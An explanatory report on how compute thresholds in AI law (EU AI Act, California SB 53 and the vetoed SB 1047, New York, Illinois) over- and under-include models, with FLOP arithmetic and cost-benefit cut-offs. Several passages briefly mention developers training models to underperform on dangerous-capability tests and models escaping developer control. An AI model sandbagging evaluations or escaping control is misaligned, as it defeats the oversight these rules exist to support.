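# Over-inclusion and under-inclusion errors in setting compute thresholds for AI regulation

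## What a compute threshold does and the two ways it can be wrong

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which legal duties apply to an AI model or its developer. It measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations in its AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. The duties range from publishing a short report about the model to testing it for dangerous abilities and paying for an outside audit.

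Legislators use compute thresholds to identify AI models that could carry out a cyberattack without supervision, escape their developers' control, or help someone make a biological weapon. Training compute is easier to observe than any of these capabilities, but it is an imperfect proxy for them. Any threshold will probably cover some models that pose no such danger and miss some that do.

### Counting the operations

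A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, a computer feeds text through the network in pieces called tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones), compares the network's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

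FLOP here means a total number of operations, not a speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The corresponding speed, operations per second, is a property of the chip. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that a widely used chip, the NVIDIA A100, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations per second.

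Developers can estimate the total from the design of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count for the purposes of the AI Act, and for large language models of the standard dense type the Commission gives this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

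6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That much compute is well above the European threshold and well below the American ones. It would take 16,000 A100 chips running at half their peak speed about five and a half months, or roughly 380,000 A100-weeks.

The other way to calculate training compute is from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of peak speed that the developer achieves. The Commission gives the example of an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, training takes about 10^23 FLOP.

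Training compute depends on both a model's parameter count and the amount of data used to train it. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, six times as many, but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover the smaller model but not the larger one.

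A compute threshold also has to specify which operations count toward the total. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training to sharpen particular skills. The Commission counts more operations, including those used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments and the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A distilled model can therefore have much of a larger model's ability while its own official total stays low.

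Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run, because the known scaling relationships concern that run, fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total compute, and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be a nuisance. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and the case for ignoring later training weakens as a developer uses more compute for it.

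Compute estimates are imprecise under any definition. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have crossed 10^25. This imprecision matters only near the threshold, and it is a smaller problem than the loose relationship between compute and danger.

### Why legislators count compute at all

A compute threshold can apply before training begins, because developers plan large training runs and reserve chips for them long in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. The main alternative, regulating models that test positive for dangerous abilities, requires a model that is at least partly trained. Some duties, such as protecting the model from theft during training, are useful only if they start earlier. The AI Act relies on developers' advance estimates. A developer must notify the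 Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the main run starts.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and the hardware formula converts chip-hours into FLOP without anyone examining the training data or the model's design. Test results are much harder to verify. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, no standard method exists for testing capabilities, different evaluators can reasonably reach different answers, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills. Developers have less reason to cheat on compute, because using less of it with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

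A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to danger. The evidence that it is begins with scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. Its capabilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, though for many purposes, such as judging whether an attack works, all-or-nothing results are what matter.

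According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the last depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" but still the best available *initial filter*, a threshold that selects models for a closer look but does not itself determine how regulators treat them. The relationship between compute and capabilities also changes over time, since better training methods achieve the same capability with less compute.

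Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, under what they call an optimistic assumption about prices. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small firms more or less automatically, which is much of its appeal to some legislators.

### The main legal lines

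The numbers in these laws look alike and do quite different jobs.

| Line (FLOP) | Where | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, Commission guidelines of 2025 | The model probably counts as "general-purpose" if it generates language, or images or video from text: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| 10^25 | EU, AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
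| 10^26 | US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (revoked) | Notice to the government of training plans, reports on how the developer secures the model, results of safety tests |
| 10^26 | California, SB 53 of 2025 | Transparency report at release, incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers |
| 10^26 | New York, RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Transparency report at release; further duties for large developers |
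| 10^26 | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act of 2026 | Transparency report, incident reports; annual outside audits of large developers from 2028 |

The European threshold of 10^23 is the least rigid of these. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines that contain it are not legally binding, and a model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, while a model below it may be general enough.

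The European threshold of 10^25 is law. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts the model in the class with systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Summaries sometimes confuse the two European numbers. For example, a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 10^25 as the threshold for a "general-purpose AI model", but under the Act it separates the riskiest general-purpose models from the rest.

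The American state laws are less flexible. The California Legislature defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one built on broad data, for general use) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a developer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that its model is harmless. New York uses the same figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and so does the Illinois Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and Illinois also reserve the heavier duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

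The federal order that President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025 also set a second threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently thought that a biology model could be dangerous at a thousandth of the general threshold.

### The two errors

Suppose the legislator has decided which models the rule is meant to cover. These models are the target class, or "dangerous" for short. Every model is then either dangerous or not, and either above the threshold or not, which gives four cases.

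| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by the rule** | Correct: duties fall where the legislator wants them | **False positive** (over-inclusion): a harmless model carries the duties |
| **Not covered** | **False negative** (under-inclusion): a dangerous model escapes the duties | Correct: a harmless model is left alone |

A false positive makes the developer spend time and money, and it takes up the regulator's attention. A false negative leaves a dangerous model without the tests or reports that might have prevented some harm. California's legislators considered both errors in the findings that open SB 53. They wanted warning of risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law.

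One example of a false positive is a model described in the Commission's guidelines that was trained on 10^24 FLOP and only transcribes speech. It produces text and used ten times the compute set by the 10^23 criterion, but it cannot do the wide range of tasks expected of a general-purpose model. Only the exception for narrow models excludes it from the general-purpose category.

The usual examples of false negatives come from biology and chemistry. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that when researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The article also notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a frontier language model. Models of this sort fall far below a threshold of 10^25. Whether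 missing them is an error depends on the target class. If the legislator means to catch any model that could help design a chemical weapon, missing MegaSyn is a false negative. If the target is general-purpose models only, as in California's definition, MegaSyn is outside the class and the threshold correctly excludes it.

### Why moving the line trades one error for the other

With a single compute threshold T, the false positives are the harmless models above T, and the false negatives are the dangerous models at or below it. Raising T can only remove models from coverage. Each harmless model removed means one fewer false positive, and each dangerous model removed means one more false negative. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase over-inclusion or reduce under-inclusion, and lowering it can never reduce over-inclusion or increase under-inclusion.

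An invented example with ten models illustrates the trade-off. Six are harmless, with training compute of 2 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Four are dangerous, with training compute of 8 × 10^24, 5 × 10^25, 3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Line | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 6 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 4 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 2 |
| 10^27 | 0 | 4 |

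No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the least compute-hungry dangerous model (8 × 10^24) used less compute than the most compute-hungry harmless one (2 × 10^26). Within that range, every choice of threshold trades one kind of error against the other. Outside it, some errors can be avoided without a trade-off. Raising the threshold from 10^24 to 7 × 10^24, for instance, exempts two harmless models and misses no dangerous ones, so 10^24 is too low in this example. If compute tracked danger perfectly, there would be no overlap, and a threshold set in the gap between the harmless and dangerous models would make no errors.

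Choosing between thresholds requires judging how bad each error is, as well as counting the errors. A threshold of 10^26 produces three errors and 10^25 produces five, but comparing only those totals treats a needless transparency report and an unexamined bioweapons risk as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. In the real world, the counts are also uncertain. Heim and Koessler note that because nobody knows well how risk varies with compute, a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive.

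Reducing both errors at once requires more information than compute alone provides. Regulators could, for example, apply a second test to models near the threshold or set a separate threshold for biology models, as the 2023 order did.

### Rules, standards and the price of a proxy

"Over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive" are legal terms that long predate concerns about AI. The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer discusses them at length in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). On his account, a rule attaches a consequence to an easily observed fact because that fact usually accompanies what the rule-maker cares about. One of his examples is a restaurant's "no dogs" rule, meant to spare diners a nuisance. The rule keeps out a dog that would have slept quietly under the table (over-inclusion) and lets in a screaming toddler (under-inclusion).

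Whether a rule is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on its purpose, and this applies to a 10^26 FLOP threshold as much as to a dog ban. Schauer also held that something counts as a rule only if it binds even in the cases where its generalisation fails. If the doorman may admit any dog that looks well-behaved, he is applying the purpose directly and the rule no longer constrains him. By that measure, California's frontier-model definition is a full rule, the EU's contestable 10^25 presumption is a weaker one, and the 10^23 criterion is closer to a rule of thumb.

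A standard, unlike a rule, states the purpose and leaves its application to later judgement. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. The AI Act contains both. Its standard is "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the 10^25 presumption is a rule added to make that standard usable.

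Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), compared the costs of rules and standards. Precise rules give the wrong result in some borderline cases. Vague standards do so less often in principle, but people cannot easily tell in advance what they require, and disputes about them are long and expensive. A sensible legislator therefore accepts some errors from a rule as long as they do less harm than the uncertainty and litigation it replaces. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), added that a legislator writing a rule decides what the law requires once, in advance, whereas under a standard everyone who has to obey or enforce the law must work that out in each case. Rules therefore save effort when the same question comes up often. Kaplow also argued that rules fit badly because they are simple, not because they are rules. A longer rule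 with more conditions can fit better, but it is harder to write and to check.

Kaplow's argument applies almost directly to a compute threshold of 10^23, because a great many developers have to work out whether they are covered. The Commission gives this reason for its criterion, saying that the conditions should be "simple to check" for the many actors involved. The argument is weaker at 10^26. Mondaq counts only a handful of models above that threshold today, and a regulator could in principle examine them one at a time.

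Predictability matters more at that scale. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know its duties beforehand, and a standard based on capabilities can't establish them then because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A compute threshold is also easier to enforce, because a regulator has to prove only that training exceeded 10^26 operations, rather than win an argument among experts over whether the model is dangerous when there is no agreed method for testing that.

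According to Heim and Koessler, this defence holds only if cruder measures trigger lighter and more reversible duties. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms that pass 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, with any remedy depending on what the assessment finds. A transparency report is easily light enough to meet this condition. The annual audits in Illinois are a heavier duty, which is perhaps why legislators there limited them to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

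## Defining which models the threshold should catch

Whether a threshold has missed a model depends on which models the legislator wanted to catch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable general models of the day. Its examples from March 2025 include QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the Commission's formula, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10^26, so QwQ-32B was probably below both thresholds. A few months later, California's legislators, who cite the report in their findings, defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

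Leaving out QwQ-32B is a false negative if legislators want to cover the most capable models, but not necessarily if they want to catch models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to state the outcome they want before designing a threshold.

### Relative and absolute targets

The European target, "high-impact capabilities", is a *relative target*, a class defined by closeness to the best models of the day. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model has to "match or exceed" the most advanced general-purpose models, so it can leave the class without changing if its rivals overtake it.

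California's target is "catastrophic risk", which its legislature defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This is an *absolute target*, a class defined by a fixed level of capability or risk that stays the same as other models become more capable.

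The best models of 2024 met the European definition but probably not the Californian one. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, was aimed at much the same harms, and its campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described them as requiring "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess". OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was then one of the most advanced models in the world. If the campaigners were right, a rule that covered GPT-4o would have been correct by the European definition and over-inclusive by the Californian one. Conversely, a model that can help make a weapon still meets an absolute definition after better models have pushed it out of a relative one. As methods improve and training runs grow, the compute threshold should fall if the target is absolute and usually rise if it is relative.

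California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, it implies that no model below the threshold can pose a catastrophic risk, so the law can never produce a false negative. The legislators evidently did not believe this, since their own findings foresee dangerous models behind the frontier. Counting the models the law wrongly leaves out therefore requires using its list of harms without the compute condition.

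### Measuring "most advanced"

The European definition leaves open how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission's research service, suggest picking a reference model that sits on the border of the class and comparing others with it. Their worked example uses four public tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They took the scores of more than 30 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. The result was

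score = −5.25 + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval

with each test result entered as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPT-4o, their illustrative reference model, scores 0.99, so any model at or above 0.99 has high-impact capabilities. An invented model that gets 50% on GPQA-diamond, 72% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval scores 1.19 and is in the class.

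Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests and the reference model every six months. If the regulator moved to a stronger reference model with a score of 1.5, the invented model would no longer be in the class. The choice of reference largely determines how big the class is, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk. The tests also become outdated quickly. In 2025, the team already suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models.

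A score of this kind makes the relative target workable, but it measures general ability. A high-scoring model may be unable to help with a weapon, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous yet do badly on all four tests.

### Capability and risk

A model's capability is what it can do. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so risk depends partly on facts outside the model. Under California's law, a model's output does not count towards catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a model can explain how to make a certain toxin and someone then publishes the method in a textbook, the model's capability has not changed, but its explanation no longer counts towards catastrophic risk.

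European law mixes the two ideas. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach (how widely people use them) or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). But a developer contesting the classification has to argue from capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). On that account, a small user base would not be enough to remove a very capable model from the class.

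Training compute helps predict a model's capability, but not who will use it or what safeguards it will have. A compute threshold is therefore better at identifying capable models than risky ones, even though risk is the reason to regulate.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

The best-known objection to regulating by compute came from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass harm, add safeguards and be able to shut them down. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to both under-inclusion and over-inclusion. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense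 of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

The complaint about small models is one of under-inclusion, and an early version of the bill partly addressed it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, that version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. The blogger Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes the standard for comparison as the performance that training with 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024, and reports that legislators later dropped this standard and added the $100 million condition. The version they passed covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model, as *The Role of Compute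 Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Even the early version would probably have missed a specialised chemistry model, because common benchmarks test general ability.

The complaint that a threshold catches models used for basic functions is about over-inclusion, and it assumes that the threshold should target dangerous *uses* instead. On that view, it should not catch a large model used to summarise restaurant reviews, whatever else the model could do.

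The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office. He described the veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Neither he nor the co-sponsors quoted there answered the point about small models.

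Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which supports the bill, claims that nobody in the debate wanted small models covered, because opponents demanded that small developers be exempt and supporters gladly agreed. This is an argument about politics and doesn't show that small models are safe. The post makes a better point when it says that the veto left nothing regulated. A veto amounts to setting the threshold at infinity, where there are no false positives and every dangerous model is a false negative. Worry about burdening harmless uses can justify the veto, but worry about missing small models can't on its own, because it is a reason to pass a broader law.

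On regulating uses, the post gives the hypothetical example of Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then fine-tunes for terrorism. A rule for the final user would have to bind al-Qaeda. This objection seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is less convincing for a bank or a hospital that uses AI to make critical decisions, because such users are easy to find and mostly obey the law.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure and excludes small models entirely. His objection to regulating models by size also applies to this law. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so he may have cared more about how burdensome the duties were than about how accurate the proxy was.

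### Why true labels are scarce

Counting errors requires knowing reliably whether each model belongs to the target class. For a relative target, benchmark scores come fairly close to showing this. For an absolute target like California's, nobody can observe it directly short of a catastrophe, so people have to infer it from test results, developers' own classifications and incidents.

Tests can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't know how to draw it out. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the AI Act drafters' remark that a model's full capabilities may become clearer only after it is on the market. Developers can also cheat. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss a developer that trains its model to do badly on the test that lowers its overall score most, or that gives the model poor tools for a test of independent work. They think reputation limits this, since customers read a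 low score as a sign of a weak product, and they would let the regulator's own result prevail if it was substantially better. Tests can also overstate a model's ability when the questions have leaked into its training data.

Developers' classifications are hard to compare. SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies could label the same model differently. A developer may also place a model in its higher-risk class because its tests could not rule out a dangerous ability. This is a sensible precaution, but recording such a model as a confirmed danger will undercount false positives if the model is in fact harmless.

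An incident is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, but the absence of incidents proves little, because people who want to do harm may not have used the model. Incident records are also skewed toward frontier models. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model within 15 days, but for other foundation models reporting is "encouraged, but not required". The law also exempts these reports from California's public records act, so outside researchers cannot count on seeing them.

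The hardest part of the problem is that the threshold decides which models are regulated and also influences which models anyone tests. In an invented case, 20 models are above the threshold and 200 are below it. Evaluators test all 20 above and find 5 dangerous, but they test only 10 of those below and find 1. Based on these results, the threshold catches 5 of 6 dangerous models. If the 10 tested models are typical of those below, about 20 of the 200 are dangerous, and the threshold catches only 5 of about 25. If evaluators chose the 10 that worried them most, the number of dangerous models below the threshold could be much closer to 1. The test results don't show which is true, but a regulator could find out more by testing a random sample of models below the threshold.

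Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only patients who screen positive get the definitive test, which makes the screening test look better at finding disease than it is. When a legislator raises a compute threshold, the models between the old and new thresholds become possible false negatives, and their developers are no longer legally required to test them and report the results. Unless those developers continue voluntarily, some of the new false negatives will go undetected.

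### What a usable definition needs

A definition of the target class should let an evaluator with realistic access to a model determine whether the model is included. Evaluators cannot directly observe a risk of contributing to 50 deaths, so someone must first turn it into tests, such as whether the model helps a novice through specified steps of making a weapon.

The definition also needs a date, because "the most advanced models" may refer to a different class every few months. A definition such as "at least as capable as GPT-4o" remains fixed until the regulator announces a new reference. SB 1047's drafters abandoned a standard dated in this way, which was the capability that 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. An absolute target needs a date as well, because the same capability can become less risky as defences improve.

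Finally, the definition should suit the duty that the law imposes. A relative target suits a duty to publish a report, because the report is meant to tell the public what the newest systems can do. If the duty is to stop a model from helping to make weapons, an absolute target fits better, since the harm doesn't depend on how the model ranks against its competitors. A legislator who imposes both duties may need two target classes, with a separate count of errors for each.

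## Weighing a burdened harmless model against a missed dangerous one

After defining the target class, a legislator has to decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one. The answer determines the minimum probability of danger that justifies covering a model.

### The cut-off probability

Covering a model has a cost, B, which includes the developer's staff time and fees, any delay to the model's release, and the regulator's own work. B is roughly the same whether or not the model is dangerous. The duties avert harm only if the model is dangerous, by making a disaster less likely or less severe. A is the expected value of the harm averted by covering a dangerous model.

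If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, covering it averts p × A of harm on average, at a cost of B. A regulator who wants to minimise expected losses should therefore cover the model when p × A is greater than B, or in other words when

p > B / A

The fraction B/A is the cut-off probability. If B is larger than A, the cut-off is above 100% and no model is worth covering.

Textbooks usually write the rule using the costs of the two errors:

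cut-off probability = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The formulas are equivalent. A false positive wastes B, the burden of the duties. A false negative saves B but leaves avoidable harm A in place, so its net loss is A − B. The two losses add up to A, and dividing the false-positive loss by that sum gives B/A again. Counting all of A as the loss from a false negative is an easy mistake that makes the cut-off slightly too low.

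Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, and duties that halve it avert $50 million (A). If the duties cost $5 million, the cut-off probability is 10%. A false positive then costs $5 million and a false negative $45 million, a cost ratio of nine, so the regulator should be willing to burden up to nine harmless models to catch one dangerous one. If the duties cost only $500,000 and averted just as much harm, the cut-off would be 1%, and burdening up to 99 harmless models would be worth it.

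A compute threshold should be judged by comparing the cut-off with the probability that a model just above the threshold is dangerous. Suppose 30% of all models above a threshold are dangerous, but only 4% of those just above it are. If the cut-off is 10%, the threshold is too low, even though the overall share is above the cut-off, because raising the threshold slightly would exempt models that aren't worth covering.

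Both A and B should include only what the law adds. If a developer would have tested its model anyway, the tests are not a cost of the law, and any harm they prevent is not a benefit of it.

### Cheap duties that avert less

The 1% cut-off assumed that duties costing a tenth as much would work equally well, which is unlikely. A published report helps stop a cyberattack only if writing it changes the developer's behaviour, or if a reader notices a problem and acts on it. The table keeps the expected harm at $100 million and varies the rest.

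| Duties | Cost (B) | Share of harm averted | Harm averted (A) | Cut-off probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and safeguards | $5 million | 50% | $50 million | 10% |
| Report, if equally effective | $500,000 | 50% | $50 million | 1% |
| Report | $500,000 | 10% | $10 million | 5% |
| Report | $500,000 | 5% | $5 million | 10% |
| Report | $500,000 | 1% | $1 million | 50% |

A report that averts 5% of the harm has the same cut-off as tests and safeguards that cost ten times as much and avert ten times as much. If the report averts less than 0.5% of the harm, it isn't worth requiring even for a model that is certain to be dangerous. Light duties therefore justify a low threshold only if there is some reason to think they work.

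A legislator can also use both kinds of duty. If the report averts 10% of the harm, requiring tests and safeguards instead costs an extra $4.5 million and averts an extra $40 million in harm when the model is dangerous. The heavier duties are therefore worth imposing only on models with more than about an 11% probability of being dangerous. Between 5% and 11%, the report alone is best. Heim and Koessler similarly say that, all else equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

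### Capping the misses

Calculating A requires putting a value on deaths, and on disasters that have never happened. A legislator who thinks this is impossible or improper can instead set a maximum acceptable rate of missed dangerous models, then choose the threshold that burdens the fewest harmless models without exceeding that rate. This is called the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it in the 1930s for testing scientific hypotheses. They limited the rate of false alarms and minimised misses, but for dangerous models it makes more sense to limit misses and minimise false alarms.

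With a single compute threshold, the method amounts to raising the line as far as the cap allows. In the invented example of six harmless and four dangerous models from the start of this report, the results are:

| Largest share of dangerous models the rule may miss | Highest permitted line (FLOP) | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just below 8 × 10^24 | 4 |
| 25% | Just below 5 × 10^25 | 2 |
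| 50% | Just below 3 × 10^26 | 0 |

The approach doesn't require stating how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one, but any cap implies a judgment about this. In this example, choosing a cap of 25% instead of zero spares two harmless models and misses one more dangerous one, which makes sense only if a miss is at most twice as bad as a needless burden. With the earlier ratio of nine to one, the right cap here would be zero. This calculation is worth doing before settling on a cap, because people who would never say that a missed bioweapons risk is only twice as bad as an unnecessary report may still pick a cap that implies it.

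A cap on the share of misses also doesn't limit their number. A rule that is allowed to miss 5% of dangerous models can miss one out of 20 or 50 out of 1,000. To enforce the cap, a regulator has to know the miss rate, which is difficult when hardly anyone tests the models below the threshold. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, no major regulatory framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Legislators have so far avoided stating how much weight a miss should carry or what share of misses is acceptable.

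### The threshold as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler's case for using the threshold as an initial filter depends on keeping the burden of false positives small. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to take a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the model from theft, but could drop them if evaluations showed that the model was safe. A harmless model caught by the threshold would then undergo a check without being regulated as dangerous.

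Other regulators also use an initial threshold to decide what to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out the full study only if it does. As an exception, Heim and Koessler think compute could determine the safeguards directly when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies.

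The cut-off rule shows how much a filter can help. Suppose a check costs $500,000, and safeguards cost another $4.5 million but are required only for models that the check finds dangerous. If the check finds 80% of dangerous models and never accuses a harmless one, covering a model is worthwhile when

p > 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × (50 − 4.5)) ≈ 1.4%

with all amounts in millions of dollars. Imposing the full $5 million of duties on every covered model gave a cut-off of 10%, so the filter justifies covering many more harmless models. But the benefit depends on the quality of the check. If it finds only one dangerous model in ten, the cut-off rises to 11%, and the filter is slightly worse than applying all the duties to everyone. This is a real concern, since Heim and Koessler acknowledge that evaluations may produce many false negatives.

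Defending the threshold as a first filter also excuses only over-inclusion, because a model below the line is never evaluated, however good the evaluations are. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, raises this problem. If the first step really imposes little burden, the natural response is to lower the line. Anyone who uses this defense for a high threshold needs a separate reason to keep it high, such as the regulator's workload.

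Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* compares a compute threshold with testing every new model for dangerous abilities. It concedes that universal testing might catch some models that a threshold would miss, but argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost many startups couldn't bear. This is a good argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against lowering the threshold or testing a sample of the models below it.

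### What compliance costs

The filter argument assumes that the first step costs little, and several groups have tried to estimate that cost. The most detailed European estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumes that a developer needs five additional full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens this work by a third. It adds the cost of an external evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The €360,000 figure is based largely on the European Commission's 2021 assessment of the costs for high-risk AI systems.

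| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost | Total investment in the model | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

The Future Society calls these costs negligible. It was campaigning for stricter rules at the time, and the memo recommends them. The estimate covers a draft article from the European Parliament, which The Future Society considered the most demanding version under negotiation, not the Act the EU adopted.

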